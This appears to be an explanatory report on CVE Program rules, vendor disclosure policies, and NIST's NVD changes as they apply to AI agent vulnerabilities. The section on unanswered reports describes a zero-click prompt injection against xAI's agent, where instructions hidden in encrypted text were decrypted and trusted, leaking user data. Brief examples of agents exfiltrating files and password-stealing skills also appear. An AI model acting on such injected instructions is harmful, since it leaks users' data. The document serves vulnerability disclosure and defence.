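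Rule 3.2.4.2, new in version 4.2.0, addresses this problem. A CNA must offer a way to request an ID without terms that restrict assigning the ID or publishing the record. A company that accepts reports only from researchers who agree never to publish without its permission, for example, doesn't meet this requirement. A CNA that fails to meet it effectively waives its right of first refusal, and the researcher can go to another CNA. The rule wouldn't release a researcher who had already accepted such terms, so it mostly helps those who read the terms before agreeing to them. Ordinary embargoes are probably still acceptable, because the CVE Program lists them among the common elements of a disclosure policy.

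The CVE Program has a similar exception in a pilot that lets frontier AI researchers act as CNAs. The researchers must work with the CNA named in a product's security policy unless restrictive terms make that impossible. If the supplier isn't a CNA, the researchers can assign an ID and publish the record after 72 hours, as long as no other CNA has done so. This could be useful for small MCP servers whose maintainers have never dealt with the program.

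### OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies

OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other "AI model safety vulnerabilities" from its CVE policy and asks researchers to report them through separate channels. This is close to NVIDIA's view that models themselves rarely need CVE IDs. OpenAI also limits IDs to exploitable flaws that it considers important.

OpenAI's treatment of hosted services is harder to justify. The company generally assigns IDs for flaws in software it distributes, but generally doesn't reserve them for flaws on its own servers. Suppose a bug lets injected text make an agent send out a user's files. The bug would probably get an ID if it were in a program that users install, but probably not if it were in a hosted version of the same agent.

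The CVE Program accepts flaws in hosted services and has a tag, "exclusively-hosted-service", for records that cover only those services. Microsoft and Amazon have both assigned IDs to such flaws, in Copilot and Kiro Web respectively.

OpenAI's policy seems to conflict with rule 4.2.3, which forbids CNAs from deciding whether to assign an ID based solely on the type of technology, such as cloud services. But OpenAI says only that it "generally" won't reserve such IDs, so it can claim to consider each case. A CNA also must not assign an ID to a flaw it intends to keep private, unless the flaw is already public or likely to become so. The program recommends disclosing flaws that could cause significant harm, but doesn't require it. A company can therefore fix a flaw in its own server and publish nothing without breaking a mandatory rule.

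Users can be affected even when they have nothing to patch. If an attacker could have read their files before the fix, users may want to check their logs and replace any passwords those files contained.

A researcher who publishes a flaw in a hosted service has a way around OpenAI's policy. The policy might count as an advance refusal, in which case the Root would have to decide at once. If the word "generally" in the policy makes that doubtful, the researcher can ask OpenAI for an ID and wait 72 hours. OpenAI asks researchers not to publicise a flaw while it works on a fix, and its CVE policy sets no time limit for this. OpenAI probably still keeps its right of first refusal, because this is a request and not a permanent ban.

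Anthropic became a CNA on 28 July 2026, according to *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026). Its scope covers software, services and open-source projects that it develops, maintains or distributes. Anthropic can therefore assign IDs to flaws in its hosted products, but the scope doesn't require it to.

Anthropic now has the first opportunity to assign IDs to flaws in its own tools, such as the MCP Inspector flaw that GitHub numbered in 2025. It would also decide first in a dispute like the one with OX Security, if the software was in its scope. Anthropic called the behaviour that OX reported "expected", so it would probably have refused an ID for the SDKs. OX could then have asked the Root to decide, because OX had published its findings.

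### Reports that end in silence

A company can also avoid a decision by not replying. The security firm Adversa AI told xAI on 3 June 2026 about a way to steal data from its AI system without the user clicking anything. disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* (2026) explains that Adversa hid instructions in encrypted text that input filters couldn't read, then got the agent to decrypt the text and trust the result. The agent leaked the user's name, approximate location, subscription level and prompts from the conversation. Adversa says xAI acknowledged the report with "no specifics and no mitigation timeline". The firm followed up twice in August, received no reply and published its findings on 20 August.

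The same technique had worked on the Deep Thinking mode of Google's Gemini, where Adversa found that success rates "had dropped significantly by August". The drop may have come from an unannounced fix or been a side effect of a routine model update. Without an advisory, outsiders can see that an attack works less often, but they can't tell whether the supplier knew about the flaw or whether a variation on the attack would still succeed.

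After publishing, Adversa could have sought a CVE ID without xAI's cooperation. It had a good argument for one, because it located the flaw in the software around the model and said it did not need fixing "at the model layer". CNAs have used similar reasoning to assign IDs to other prompt injections. *Policy Pulse* warns that companies will misfile such reports if they send everything labelled "AI vulnerability" to a model-safety team. OpenAI's separate channels carry this risk if the people sorting reports look only at the label.

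Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities to a national response team, but not to the public. They must send a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. These requirements don't apply to attacks that only researchers have demonstrated.

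A lack of CVE records also doesn't show that a product is safe. In August 2026, CISA told US federal agencies that the CVE program "is not a comprehensive list of cybersecurity vulnerabilities" and that they should also fix flaws that don't qualify for IDs, such as those in unique configurations of a web service. An agent that an agency has assembled for its own use could easily have such flaws.

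### The Cloud Security Alliance's CNA

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit industry organisation, wants a larger role in handling agent vulnerabilities. Its AI arm, the CSAI Foundation, focuses on how agents identify themselves, get permission to act and work together. CSA has become a CNA, but TechInformed quotes its initial scope as "addressing vulnerabilities in our software tools". Meanwhile, CSA is organising research and operational projects on agent-specific coordination.

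CSA therefore can't yet assign an ID to a flaw in another organisation's MCP server. It could apply for a wider scope, which would need approval from its Root and the program's Secretariat, but suppliers that are CNAs would keep their right of first refusal. A wider scope would be most useful for open-source components whose maintainers aren't CNAs. It wouldn't let CSA assign an ID to a skill written to steal passwords, because the ban on assigning IDs to malicious code applies to every CNA unless the CVE Board grants an exception.

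### NIST's change of April 2026

On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped trying to enrich every CVE record. NIST (2026) explained that submissions had risen 263 percent between 2020 and 2025 and were nearly a third higher in early 2026 than a year before. Its staff had enriched almost 42,000 records in 2025, 45 percent more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind. NIST's Harold Booth told a conference on the day of the change that "our ability to keep up is just not there," according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

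NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* lists the three groups that now have priority:

- **Exploited flaws:** those in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, which NIST aims to enrich within one business day.
- **Government software:** flaws in software used within the federal government.
- **Critical software:** flaws in software that meets the definition under Executive Order 14028.

The NVD still lists all other CVE records, but NIST labels them "lowest priority" and doesn't schedule them for immediate enrichment. Users can request enrichment by email. NIST also moved its backlog of records from before March 2026 to an unscheduled category. It no longer routinely calculates its own severity score when the CNA has supplied one.

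The criteria don't mention agents, so their effect on agents depends on how NIST applies them. Critical software includes programs designed to run with elevated privileges or with direct access to computing resources. An agent that runs commands on a developer's machine could meet that definition. But Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) lists product types such as identity systems, operating systems and hypervisors, which have little in common with a small MCP server for taking notes. NIST probably won't enrich the record for a flaw in such a server unless attackers exploit the flaw or a federal agency uses the server.

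#### Product names

Losing the product names probably hurts defenders most. NVD analysts write them in a standard format called Common Platform Enumeration (CPE), which lets a program compare a record with a company's software inventory. CISA, which enriches records separately, stopped writing CPE entries in December 2024. This left NIST as the only government source, according to the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026). Writing an entry takes longest when the product isn't yet in NIST's dictionary of names, which must often be true of new agent components.

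Package scanners depend less on NIST. GitLab's entry for the MCP Inspector, for instance, uses the package's npm name. At the CVE Program's forum in July, Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat recommended package URLs (PURLs) to link flaws to the software that contains them. If CNAs themselves published the package names, scanners could match many agent components without waiting for NIST.

#### Severity scores

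NIST's decision on scores removes a second opinion in cases like EchoLeak, where the NVD's score was lower than Microsoft's. It is unclear how useful such opinions are. The Inspector General's office had two of its own specialists score each of 69 vulnerabilities, and their answers to the CVSS questions were identical for only eight (12 percent).

That test exaggerates the disagreement, because two sets of answers can differ in one detail and still produce similar scores. NIST also says its analysts train for several months and double-check their scores. Still, the result suggests that scores differ partly because of who assigned them.

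A flaw in Citrix's networking software shows the limits of an independent score. *Policy Pulse* reports that in June 2026 Citrix said the flaw could cause a denial of service. In August, researchers at watchTowr Labs showed that an attacker could use it to run code without logging in. NVD analysts use only public information, so they might well have repeated Citrix's mistake until watchTowr published its findings. In this case, defenders needed someone to investigate the product more than another score.

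### NIST's request for comments

In August 2026, NIST asked for suggestions on modernising the NVD, with comments closing on 13 October. The request's full title refers to "the Age of Artificial Intelligence", according to disclose.io's *NIST Wants to Modernize the NVD* (2026). ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026) notes that NIST asked whether current identifiers, product names and severity scores are sufficient for an AI-driven environment.

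Respondents could have raised poisoned tool descriptions or malicious skills under those questions. But NIST's *Shaping the NVD for the Future* emphasizes AI as a tool for finding flaws and processing records. NIST is developing an AI tool called V-etalon to help with enrichment, though faster enrichment alone wouldn't change which flaws can have IDs. NIST is also revising CPE, partly to make it work better for hardware. Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek's reply to the request, *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, proposes four structural changes to the wider CVE ecosystem.

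### What a new catalogue would cost

NIST's backlog is a tempting argument for a separate agent catalogue, but it concerns the completeness of records, not the scope of the CVE Program. The remedies are different:

| Problem | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The rules exclude the flaw | The malicious skill math-calculator | Different rules, or another list |
| The supplier doesn't assign an ID | A flaw in one of OpenAI's hosted services | Publishing the flaw and using the 72-hour rule |
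| The record lacks details | A flaw in a little-known MCP server | Fuller records from CNAs, or more enrichment |

A new catalogue could fill the gap in the first row, but people would still need to check and maintain its entries. In the 2023 fiscal year, CISA gave the NVD nearly $3.8 million, about half its funding, which implies a total of roughly $7.5 million. NIST relied almost entirely on one contractor for enrichment, and the work nearly stopped when the contract lapsed in February 2024. NIST signed a new contract in May, but the new team wasn't fully trained until November. The backlog grew from about 13,000 records in June 2024 to more than 27,000 at the end of 2025. AVE has a similar weakness because it depends on one company, Bawbel.

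Separate catalogues also duplicate work. The Inspector General's office found at least 21,000 cases between May 2024 and December 2025 in which NIST and CISA had both completed the same enrichment task for the same vulnerability, and estimated the waste at about $200,000. This happened even though the agencies belong to the same government and used the same contractor, so independent companies with competing catalogues would probably find duplication even harder to avoid.

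AI has made checking reports more work overall, even though it speeds up some tasks. Participants in the CVE Program's forum said that it helped them draft records and reproduce flaws, but they also described duplicate reports, invented evidence and widespread burnout. Some had seen the volume of reports rise tenfold. False reports are also harder to spot now because many look professional. A new catalogue open to public submissions would likely face the same problems.

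Good AI-generated reports need human attention too. Anthropic (2026) reports that its search for flaws in other people's software had produced 37,966 candidate findings by 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94.2 percent. Anthropic and the firms had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers, who had patched 629. Some reports were probably too recent for a fix, but review and repair still appear to take far more time than discovery.

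Cataloguing individual skills could quickly become a lot of work, because confirming that a skill is harmful takes much more effort than listing it. If a reviewer needed 30 minutes for each of the 8,126 skills that SkillScan flagged, checking them all would take about 4,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for two people. That would cover two marketplaces at a single point in time.

Operators would also have to settle disputes. The CVE Program has a process for challenging its records, and CNAs can mark a record as "disputed" with an explanation. A Root or a higher body handles overlaps between CNAs' scopes. Disputes over malicious skills could be more bitter, because publishing an entry may mean accusing a named author of intending harm. The catalogue would need someone to hear appeals and correct mistakes, ideally before other companies' scanners copy the entry.

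A list of attack classes takes much less work to maintain, which helps explain how a small company can publish AVE. Maintaining its 48 records doesn't require anyone to investigate every harmful skill, so the people who use the list have to find and confirm each one themselves.
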